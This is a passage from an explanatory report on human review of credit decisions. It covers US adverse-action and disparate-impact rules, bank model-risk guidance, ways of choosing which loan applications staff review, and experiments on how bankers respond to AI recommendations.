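The shortfalls add up to 29 points, which is how far her score fell below the cut-off. Her use of her card limits accounts for most of the gap, so an accurate notice would list "proportion of card balances to card limits" first and "time in current job" second. The other two factors helped her score and do not belong on the notice.

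She can act on this reason. The lender's data show that she owes $1,840 on cards with limits totalling $2,000, so she is using 92% of her limits. If her bank raised one limit last month and the total is now $5,000, the correct figure is 37%, and she can ask the bureau to correct its file.

The interpretation also allows a comparison with all applicants, which can change the order of the reasons. If all applicants average 52 points for card use and 58 for time in the job, her shortfalls are 34 and 36, so time in the job comes first. A lender should therefore choose one method and use it consistently. A machine-learning model has no table of points, so lenders often use separate software to estimate how much each input contributed. Those estimates also depend on the comparison group.

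Suppose a freelance translator earns $6,000 a month and applies to a lender whose model uses occupation. Compared with applicants at the cut-off, her occupation lowers her score by 38 points, while her income raises it by 12 and her low debts raise it by 4. Her score is 578, which is 22 points below the cut-off. When the lender set up its notices, someone matched the occupation input to the standard reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", thinking that occupation predicts earnings. She receives that reason and sends in two years of tax returns, which don't change the result because her income had already raised her score.

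In a circular on artificial intelligence and complex credit models, the CFPB (2024) told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused an applicant. In one of its examples, a lender refuses an applicant because of her profession but tells her that her income was insufficient. The accurate reason is "occupation", even if it surprises her.

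The Bureau has since withdrawn that circular, one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn in May 2025 (Forvis Mazars, 2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists an earlier circular on complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May. Lenders no longer have the Bureau's worked examples, but section 1002.9 still requires them to give specific reasons, and its official interpretation still requires those reasons to be accurate.

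A reviewer who reads only the translator's notice cannot find the error. The reviewer also needs each input's contribution to the score and the table that matches inputs to reasons. The reviewer can then test the notice by improving the stated factor and running the application again. If the translator's score stays below 600 when her income is doubled but rises above 600 when her occupation is changed, the notice gives the wrong reason. Because the error is in the table, the lender should then look for everyone else who received that reason.

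### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

ECOA also bars a lender from treating an applicant worse because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. Such disparate treatment can come from a human reviewer as easily as from a model. An analyst who phones white applicants to clear up a discrepancy but declines Black applicants with the same discrepancy breaks the law, even if every scored factor is neutral. Lenders therefore need written criteria for when staff ask for more documents or override a score.

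Until July 2026, Regulation B also covered disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Its official interpretation gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. This minimum might exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate than others, but would probably be lawful if the lender could show that it was related to creditworthiness.

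On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed this test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, it was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had said ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups.

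The Bureau based its case on the wording of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. It concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). Winthrop & Weinstine add that the Supreme Court has not held that disparate-impact claims are available under every anti-discrimination statute. In 2015 the Court allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that act forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable on a protected ground. ECOA has no similar phrase.

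Critics of the rule rely on the statute's history. Congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test for credit, regulators wrote one into Regulation B, and Congress amended ECOA several times without removing it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which advocates for low-income consumers, describes the rule as only an assertion that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. It reports that a suit pending in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to vacate the rule.

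ECOA's lack of effects language gives the Bureau a serious argument, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* therefore treats it as unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

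A lender that follows the rule in the meantime has some protection, because ECOA protects those who act in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes it down. This protection covers only liability under ECOA, and it does not excuse a lender that knowingly uses a proxy, such as a postcode chosen because most of its residents are Black, since that is disparate treatment.

### Where disparate impact still applies

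The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and loans to build, improve or repair a home. The 2015 decision interpreted the act itself, so the CFPB cannot reverse that ruling by rewriting Regulation B. A lender that uses the same model for car loans and home improvement loans still has a reason under federal law to check the model for disparate impact.

Bank examiners are now less likely to make that check. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, has dropped disparate impact from its fair-lending supervision to comply with an executive order of April 2025. FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* supports the change, partly because it makes AI easier to use in lending, and cites banks' past complaints that examiners compared them with unsuitable peers. Borrowers and state authorities can still bring disparate impact claims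 where the law allows them.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's refinancing model had used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's borrowers who default on their student loans. Two graduates with the same income, debts and payment record could therefore receive different scores because of where they had studied. The attorney general also alleged that using this rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms.

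The state also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, which shows permanent residence. It alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its own staff and had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. The claim about training matters to anyone who expects human judgement to correct a model, because a model trained on inconsistent underwriters' decisions can repeat those inconsistencies in every later case. The parties settled, and no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement required Earnest to set up written policies, testing and oversight for its models and to report to the attorney general.

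New York's investigation of the Apple Card, by contrast, found no unlawful discrimination against women, by either disparate treatment or disparate impact. It followed a complaint in November 2019 by the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson, who wrote online that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. The state's Department of Financial Services examined Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. The department published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021.

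In the complaints it examined, the department found that the bank could cite lawful factors for its decisions, such as income, debts and credit history. Many couples had assumed they would get the same credit limit because they shared finances, but the bank assessed each spouse separately. A wife who was an authorised user of her husband's card could have much less credit history than he did, even if they paid the bill together. The department still criticised the bank's customer service and transparency.

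An analyst could have explained one applicant's Apple Card credit limit from that person's file, but the department had to compare many applicants statistically to judge whether women as a group fared worse.

### Bank supervision under SR 26-2

Federal bank supervisors have their own expectations of the people who check models. Until 2026 these came from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, introduced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion under SR 11-7. Smaller banks may still find it useful if they depend heavily on complex models.

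The agencies kept the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis of a model. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the people who do this analysis need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed. EU law sets much the same requirements for someone who reviews an individual refusal, but the US guidance concerns review of the model itself, which applicants cannot demand.

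SR 26-2 narrows the definition of a model to complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A logistic regression scorecard would normally count as a model, but the example lender's faulty rule, which counted benefit income as zero, probably would not. A bank that checks only what SR 26-2 defines as a model could miss this kind of error.

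The definition of model risk has also changed. SR 11-7 described it as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, while SR 26-2 refers to adverse *financial* consequences. A bank that ranks its models only by financial exposure will give little attention to a model that wrongly refuses a small group of sound applicants, even though ECOA still applies to those refusals.

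The new guidance also leaves banks more discretion. They can match the depth and timing of validation to each model's importance, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance. Examiners can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on the soundness and legal compliance of scoring models.

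SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, but examiners were still asking about both. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination, including how each bank organises human review. The agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not required particular practices.

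### The Comptroller's framework for AI

The OCC addressed the omission on 4 November 2026 by announcing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as federal agencies have since an executive order in October, not a system more capable than people. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no new expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it.

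The framework's illustrative risk scale has four tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier, labelled critical, and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The score for each use depends on the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how sensitive the data are. It also depends on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice.

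Suppose a bank has a language model read applicants' bank statements and summarise their income for an analyst. The analyst makes the decision, so the bank might place this use in the second tier. If the summary leaves out a pension and the analyst declines the applicant for low income, the stated reason, "insufficient income", describes what the analyst considered but not the applicant's actual income. The bank can catch the mistake only if it keeps the bank statement with the summary and the analyst looks at both.

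The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves each action before it takes effect and one who watches a system and can step in. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC wants oversight to be meaningful in either case, and that clicking an approve button may not be enough. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks that they may have to prove their oversight is meaningful. Records of when reviewers approved or intervened can help show whether their oversight worked.

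Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework does too little for borrowers. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the OCC does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group also says the framework omits the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

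The complaint about reasons is only partly fair. Regulation B already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, whether or not they used AI, and the framework refers to adverse action notices. But a bank can satisfy the framework without anyone outside the bank checking that the reasons are true, and an audit would add that check. The objection about fair lending is stronger, because the OCC has also told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. A bank may now be the only party with the data to notice that its model refuses one group far more often than another.

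### Colorado's attempt at a right to appeal

Colorado has gone further than federal law towards a right to human review. Its 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about lending, jobs, housing and other important matters. As passed, the act required a lender that used such a system in refusing an applicant to tell her the principal reasons and how the system had contributed. It also required the lender to let her correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

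The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, which gave lawmakers another regular session to rewrite it. The 2024 text may therefore no longer describe a lender's duties in Colorado. Before designing an appeals process based on that text, a lender has to check whether the current statute still includes the right to human review, in what form, and from what date.

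The 2024 text could also have exempted many banks. A bank counted as compliant if its supervisor examined it under published AI guidance or rules that were at least as strict as the act's own and required regular audits for discrimination. SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework would be weak grounds for claiming this exemption, since neither sets enforceable requirements. A nonbank student loan company such as Earnest could not have claimed it.

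## Choosing which applications a person reviews

Under the EU's credit directive, a lender must review an application if the applicant asks. In most other cases the lender chooses which applications a person reviews, and staff time limits the number. The example lender's system refers 1,500 applications a month. At 20 minutes each, these take 500 hours, or four people's work if each reviewer spends 125 hours a month on applications. Reviewing all 3,000 recommended declines as well would take another 1,000 hours and eight more people.

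Some lenders have a person review every application. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers hold an online meeting of about 30 minutes with each applicant before deciding. At 30 minutes per application, the example lender would need 5,000 hours a month, or 40 reviewers. The Chinese company's customers typically borrow several hundred thousand yuan, so it can spend more on each decision than a bank lending 9,000 euros.

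A lender can also have people review the declines and leave the approvals to the system. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages in the United States, described such an arrangement for its TOTAL scorecard around 2016. Lenders could not refuse a borrower an FHA-insured mortgage solely because of the scorecard's risk assessment, so applications that the system did not accept went to an underwriter. Underwriters did not need to do a credit review of the applications it accepted.

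### The cost of reviewing every decline

Suppose 120 of the example lender's 3,000 declines are wrong, meaning the applicant's true risk is below the cut-off and she can afford the loan. Suppose also that reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong declines they see and 10% of the right ones. The table compares reviewing all 3,000 declines with reviewing 300 flagged ones, 60 of which are wrong.

| | All 3,000 declines | 300 flagged declines |
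|---|---|---|
| Wrong declines among them | 120 (4%) | 60 (20%) |
| Wrong declines that reviewers correct | 84 | 42 |
| Right declines that reviewers wrongly reverse | 288 | 24 |
| Share of reversals that are correct | 23% | 64% |
| Hours | 1,000 | 100 |

The reviewers are equally good in both columns. They do more harm in the first because 2,880 of the 3,000 declines are right, and wrongly reversing 10% of those creates 288 mistakes, when there are only 120 wrong declines to correct. If reviewers wrongly reversed only 2% of the right declines, they would create 58 mistakes.

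By the break-even formula, with a margin of 600 euros on a repaid loan and a loss of 5,400 on a default, a loan to someone with a 5% chance of default earns 300 euros on average, and a loan to someone with a 15% chance loses 300. If wrongly declined applicants typically have the lower risk and rightly declined applicants the higher, reviewing all 3,000 files costs the lender 61,200 euros a month before it pays the reviewers. Reviewing only the 300 flagged files earns 5,400 euros, or 54 euros for each hour of review. On these assumptions, reversals do more good than harm only where more than one decline in eight is wrong.

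However, flagging leaves 78 wrong declines standing each month, compared with 36 if staff review everything, and 60 of the 78 never reach a reviewer. The sum in euros omits the value of a loan to a borrower who needs it and the harm to one who cannot afford it. A lender that gives those more weight may want to review more files, but it still needs flags that pick out a group of files with many wrong decisions.

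### Scores near the cut-off

The most common flag is a score close to the cut-off, as with the yellow light in German banks. Near the cut-off, a small piece of evidence can change the decision. Suppose the cut-off is a 10% chance of default and a payslip lowers the estimate by three percentage points. An applicant at 11% drops to 8% and gets the loan, while one at 25% drops to 22% and is still refused. Reviewing applications near the cut-off therefore finds many errors, but they cost the lender little, since a loan at 11% risk loses only 60 euros on average.

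Sending only yellow-band applications to a person misses those with a clear but wrong score. An adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the severance pay easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income and would always decline him. Moderately widening the yellow band would not help, because his lack of income puts his score well below it.

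A change in the economy can cause a model to make the same kind of error in thousands of applications at once. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) hypothesises that car lenders keep human underwriters as a safeguard against models that fail when conditions no longer match their training data. If a lender refers only applications that score near the cut-off, those underwriters would not see the ones that an outdated model scores far from it.

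A lender also has to choose the right measure of uncertainty. A common one is entropy, which for a chance of default p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Distance from the lender's cut-off is a better measure than entropy for choosing which applications to review. Entropy is highest, at 1, when the chance of default is 50%, which suits a system that chooses whichever outcome is more likely. But a lender with a 10% cut-off would clearly decline an applicant with a 50% chance of default, while an applicant exactly at the cut-off has an entropy of only 0.47. If the lender referred every file with an entropy above 0.9, reviewers would see applicants with risks between about 32% and 68%, nearly all of them clear declines.

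Even a well-chosen band may refer applicants from some groups more often than others. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that lenders' data are often less informative about groups that have borrowed less or suffered discrimination, so models' predictions about them are less certain. More of these applicants then wait for a manual review and depend on the judgement of an individual loan officer. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

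They mainly object to a design that hides uncertain predictions from the reviewer. They think a lender would struggle to justify it if recalibrating the model, or showing the prediction with a warning, would also reduce errors. This is a legal argument about a hypothetical lender, and they accept that the warning may not improve decisions in practice. Referral can also benefit an applicant whom the system would otherwise have refused. A lender can find out which effect is larger by recording referral rates, waiting times and outcomes for each group, where the law allows it to hold the data.

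### Contradictory data and life events

A referral rule based on the applicant's data can catch errors at any score. For example, the system might refer every declined application in which the recorded income is well below the regular payments into the applicant's account. At the example lender, this rule would catch the 60 people whose benefit income the system counted as zero. They could be the 60 wrong declines among the 300 flagged files. The other 240 could be people whose accounts also receive money that isn't income, such as a flatmate's share of the rent. Once reviewers have found the pattern, the lender should fix the way the system counts benefit income instead of paying reviewers to correct the same error every month.

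Checks for missing or contradictory data find typing errors, credit bureau records that belong to somebody else and documents that the software misread, but they miss data that are complete and consistent yet misleading. For example, the man with the severance pay had no salary, and his application and bank statements would both have shown this.

A lender can list life events that make past or present income a poor guide to future income, such as retirement, parental leave or a return to work after illness, and refer any applicant who reports one to a human reviewer. The application form must then let applicants report these events, and a question about recent or expected changes in income would cover most of them without asking for a diagnosis. The rule would still miss events that are not on the list and applicants who do not mention theirs.

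A longer list can add more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose 200 declined applicants a month report a change of employer and only 10 of those declines are wrong. That rate is 5%, well below the one in eight at which corrections and wrong reversals would be equal. Reviewers would correct 7 declines and wrongly reverse 19. The lender could narrow the rule to people whose new salary is higher than the one on file.

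### The applicant's request

Applicants often know things that the data leave out, so the decisions they ask a person to review tend to include many wrong ones. From 2011, small businesses in the UK could appeal under an independently supervised scheme when a large bank refused them credit or attached unfair conditions. The Independent's *Small talk* reports 3,518 appeals in the year to March 2014, of which almost 32% succeeded. A successful appeal doesn't prove that the business would have repaid, but the success rate is about eight times the 4% of declines assumed to be wrong at the example lender.

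Few businesses used the scheme. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Loosening the purse strings*, the scheme had handled about 8,000 cases since it began, and both the government and the independent reviewer thought too few firms knew of it. Consumers who have just been refused a loan may be even less likely to appeal. If 150 of the 3,000 declined applicants ask for a review and 45 of them were wrongly declined, the other 75 wrongly declined applicants did not ask. They may not have read the notice, or may have believed the refusal was correct.

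People who are confident in the local language and used to dealing with banks will find it easier to appeal, so a lender that relies on requests will correct more errors for them. Such a lender will also review few approvals, because hardly anyone appeals against one.

### Random samples of declines and approvals

All these routes depend on the lender or the applicant suspecting an error. A random sample can show how many errors they miss, because it includes applications that nobody suspected. US mortgage rules have long required such a sample for refusals. A federal handbook, reproduced in ACES's *Operational Compliance* (2015), required lenders to review a random statistical sample of rejected applications every month, within 90 days of the end of the month of the decision. Under an earlier version, described in National Mortgage Professional's *The Importance of Quality Control*, lenders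 could instead review at least 10% of rejections. Reviewers had to confirm that the reasons were valid and that a senior person had agreed to each refusal.

The example lender needs 50 hours to review a sample of 150 declines. If 4% of declines are wrong, the sample will contain six wrong declines on average, but the number can vary by chance from about 2 to 11. After six monthly samples, the lender has reviewed 900 files, enough to estimate the error rate at between roughly 3% and 5%. Samples often miss rare errors. If a fault affects six of the 3,000 declines in a month, a sample of 150 has about a one in four chance of including any of them.

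Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result much more than chance does. In a sample with six wrong declines and 144 right ones, reviewers with the assumed error rates would reverse about 4 of the wrong ones and 14 of the right ones. The lender would count 18 or 19 reversals and conclude that over 12% of its declines were wrong, three times the true figure. The lender should therefore have a second person check sampled files independently and allow more than 20 minutes for each.

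Random selection also lets a lender measure what review adds. LendingClub, a US lending platform, randomly selected some borrowers for verification by staff. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared them with unverified borrowers who had identical credit profiles on paper. The verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the staff's adjustments predicted defaults beyond what the model had predicted. If LendingClub had verified only borrowers who looked doubtful, nobody could have told whether the reviewers had detected extra risk or had simply received riskier files. The study covers loan pricing, so it does not show whether reviewers can spot applications that were wrongly declined.

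The lender also needs to sample approvals, because unaffordable loans also harm borrowers. The applicant who would be 70 euros short every month has a 4% chance of default, far from the cut-off. Her data are consistent, she has reported no life event, and she is pleased to get the money, so none of the other four routes would send her application to a reviewer. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a wrong approval looks like a good result at first and hurts the borrower later. If 3% of the 5,500 monthly approvals are unaffordable, that affects 165 people, more than the 120 whom the lender wrongly declines each month.

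Sampling only declines would also mean that reviews could only increase the number of loans, and the lender would learn only about applicants it should have accepted. With 150 approvals in the sample, reviewers can compare the system's estimate of living costs with the bank statements. If they recognised every unaffordable loan, they would find four or five in an average month.

The best time to review the sampled approvals is before the customer signs, because a lender in the EU normally cannot cancel a loan over its own faulty assessment. Reviewing them then briefly delays 150 applicants, most of whom will get their loan. A review after signing can still lead the lender to correct its estimate of living costs for later applicants.

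Six reviewers have 750 hours a month, enough to review 2,250 files. The example lender could fit in all five routes by narrowing the band near the cut-off so that the system refers 1,350 applications instead of 1,500.

| Route | Files | Hours | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score near the cut-off | 1,350 | 450 | Small misjudgements of risk | Clear scores that are wrong |
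| Missing or contradictory data | 300 | 100 | Wrong, missing or misread data | Consistent data that mislead |
| Listed life events | 150 | 50 | Income that is about to change | Unlisted or unreported events |
| Applicant's request | 150 | 50 | Facts known only to the applicant | Applicants who do not ask; unaffordable approvals |
| Random declines | 150 | 50 | Common errors that no rule anticipates | Rare errors |
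| Random approvals | 150 | 50 | Unaffordable loans at any score | Rare errors |

### Training a system to choose the files

The evidence suggests that it is hard to guess where a person can help, yet all these rules except random sampling assume that the lender or the applicant knows. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that human underwriters performed about as well as an algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which lenders are most likely to refer. Chen and colleagues also found that loan officers added less to profit on complex applications. The officers added more when they used information the model lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit, especially when it led them to approve someone the model would have declined. A difficult application is therefore worth referring only if a person can find out something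 that the system cannot.

Two accounts of one experiment seem to disagree about whether discretion helps lenders judge applicants with little on record. Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of a group of lenders more freedom to adjust a model's credit decisions. The adjustments predicted how the lenders' portfolios would perform, but lenders without this freedom did just as well at judging borrowers traditionally classed as opaque. Chen and colleagues report that in this experiment discretion helped especially with private clients who had no social media accounts.

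Learning to defer is a method that estimates from past decisions where a person is likely to do better and refers those cases. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain how it differs from referring the cases where the model is least certain. The system is trained to minimise the total loss

Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × Mᵢ + sᵢ × (Rᵢ + c)]

For each application i, sᵢ is 1 if the system refers it to a reviewer and 0 if the model decides it. Mᵢ is the loss from the model's decision, Rᵢ is the loss from the reviewer's decision, and c is the cost of a review. The best policy is to refer an application when the expected value of Rᵢ + c is less than the expected value of Mᵢ.

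Suppose the model has a 52% chance of being right about an applicant at the cut-off, and a reviewer has a 55% chance. For a second applicant, who has just retired with a lump sum, the model has an 80% chance and the reviewer 92%. A rule based on the model's uncertainty refers the first applicant, which raises the chance of a correct decision by three percentage points. Learning to defer would refer the second, which raises it by 12. It can therefore find some of the wrong scores far from the cut-off, which the first rule misses. But if the application form has no field for the lump sum, the system cannot tell the second applicant apart from anyone else without a salary.

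### Tests and assumptions

No published test of learning to defer seems to have used real loan officers and loan repayments. The nearest is a fraud study, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), which used applications to open a bank account and nine simulated fraud analysts, each with a limit on how many files they could review. The method estimates how likely each analyst is to be wrong about each file, then assigns all the files together so that the total cost of errors is as low as the limits allow. On average it reduced that cost by 8.4%.

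The applications were artificial too, generated by software from a bank's anonymised records. *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a similar dataset, warns that models trained on such data tend to raise more false fraud alerts for people aged 50 and over. A simulated analyst makes errors according to a formula, whereas Chen and colleagues found that real loan officers added less to profit at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. A system trained on the officers' morning decisions might therefore send them the wrong files in the evening.

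Leitão and colleagues identify several conditions of the standard method that a lender would rarely meet. The method needs a human decision on every past application, including those no person saw. Alves and colleagues reduced this to one reviewer's decision per case, but the example lender's reviewers have seen mostly unclear files, so there is little evidence of how they would handle a plain decline. The method also assumes that reviewers will keep deciding as they did before. And if the lender trains the scoring model together with the referral rule, the model can become useless on the files referred to reviewers. The lender then cannot use it to advise the reviewers, or to decide those files when two reviewers are ill.

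The hardest condition to meet is knowing which past decisions were right, because lenders see repayment outcomes only for the loans they make, a problem known as selective labels. *RMT-Net* (2022) notes that even LendingClub's public data, which include rejected applications, have no repayment outcomes for them. If a reviewer and the model both declined an applicant, the system cannot learn whether they were wrong.

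*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) partly avoids this problem by learning from the rewards of past actions instead of from correct answers. For a lender, the reward could be profit, which is zero for every declined application and becomes known for every loan. But if reviewers never approved anyone with severance pay, there is still no record of what such a loan would earn. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that keeps learning while it runs. Its feedback is delayed and depends on which cases it refers. For a lender, each round could take a year.

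A lender can test whether referral helps, whatever rule it uses. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing cases just on either side of the referral threshold. If the example lender's system declines everyone below 580 and refers scores from 580 to 620, applicants at 579 and 580 are almost identical except that the second group gets a review. The lender doesn't know whether the declines at 579 were right, but it knows they earned nothing. If the applications at 580 earn more than the review costs, referral is profitable at that edge of the band. This result applies only to applicants near 580, so the lender still needs its random sample to learn about people with much lower scores.

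## How well people review lending recommendations

The calculations for the example lender rest on the assumption that reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong declines they see and 10% of the right ones. Whether review helps borrowers depends largely on these two rates. No lender seems to have published both rates for its own staff, but researchers have tested how people use loan recommendations, both in online experiments and inside lending companies.

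Reviewers may follow the system too readily (automation bias) or reject recommendations that would have given better results (algorithm aversion). Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only automation bias, but in an experiment with 705 bankers, algorithm aversion cost them more money than automation bias did.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in Germany and Italy in 2023. It involved 1,411 professionals, half in banking, who chose whom to lend to, and half in human resources (HR), who chose whom to hire.

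In the first stage, 528 members of the public played the applicants in what economists call a trust game. Each received a loan of 100 points, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and then chose how much of the 300 to return. On average they returned 108 points, so lending to them was slightly profitable. For the hiring half of the experiment, the same people added up numbers under a time limit.

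The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, a score for motivation and self-confidence, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality, which reduced the lending model's accuracy from 92% to 85%.

In the last stage, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. Both AIs graded each applicant on each characteristic and overall. The researchers told participants whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each banker earned 4.30 euros for every 100 points that one of their chosen applicants had paid back.

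| Average repayment per 100 points lent | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers without an AI did no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their results. They would have earned 10 points more per loan by always following the generic AI. This fits the definition of algorithm aversion, but the gap probably exaggerates how much good advice they ignored. The models were trained on the same 528 people the bankers were judging, and would probably do worse with new applicants. Also, 10 points were worth only 43 cents, so busy bankers had little reason to study the grades.

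Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. They also rated the two as equally fair and accurate, despite the researchers' warning. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow its recommendations more than the others. A lender therefore learns little by asking its reviewers how much they rely on the AI.

### How weak advice can still change who gets a loan

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They would have reached the same rate by following the AI in a tenth of their choices and splitting the rest evenly between the two applicants.

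That small influence matters if the AI consistently favors one group. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman in each of 1,000 pairs of loan applicants, and would choose 500 women without the AI. The AI recommends the man in 800 pairs. The reviewers defer to it in 100 pairs, which gives 80 loans to men and 20 to women, and they split the other 900 evenly regardless of its recommendation. In total, 530 men and 470 women get a loan. The reviewers reject the AI's recommendation in 450 pairs, but women still get 30 fewer loans than they would have without it.

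No reviewer would notice such a shift in 12 choices, but the two groups with an AI made 11,412 choices in total, enough for the researchers to detect differences of a few percentage points. The researchers also accounted for the applicants' characteristics, so the effect cannot simply be due to the AI and the participants favoring the same applicants.

Staff who often depart from a score are not necessarily deciding independently of it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the test is whether lenders draw strongly on the score. A court would probably not find that lenders who followed a score 55% of the time met that test, but the score would still change who received credit.

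### Gender and nationality

Without an AI, participants chose a woman over a comparable man about 54% of the time. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, choices shifted towards men, but two accounts of the experiment differ on how far. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the shift produced discrimination against women. The summary of the 2025 report gives the same finding, but the report's detailed analysis shows that participants overall still preferred women, though less strongly, and that the preference reversed only among male participants.

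The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italian applicants. The 2025 report is inconsistent about whether this influence was stronger among German or Italian participants. The fair AI did not change the German participants' preference for German applicants. It is unclear why this AI, which ignored both gender and nationality, reduced only gender bias.

Removing nationality from a lender's model stops the model from adding a preference for some nationalities, but reviewers who see an applicant's nationality can still act on their own. Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether fair advice helps biased people discriminate more precisely by showing them how applicants compare in other respects. They found no sign of this. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

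These results have some limits when applied to credit. The bankers who decided without an AI showed no significant bias by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income. The main comparisons between the AIs combine bankers with HR staff, so they do not show how much the generic AI would shift the decisions of a bank's own reviewers.

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Many put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. They also wanted to know how their decisions had turned out, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the answers suggest that a reviewer may notice a biased recommendation and still follow it.

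### What the simulated loans leave out

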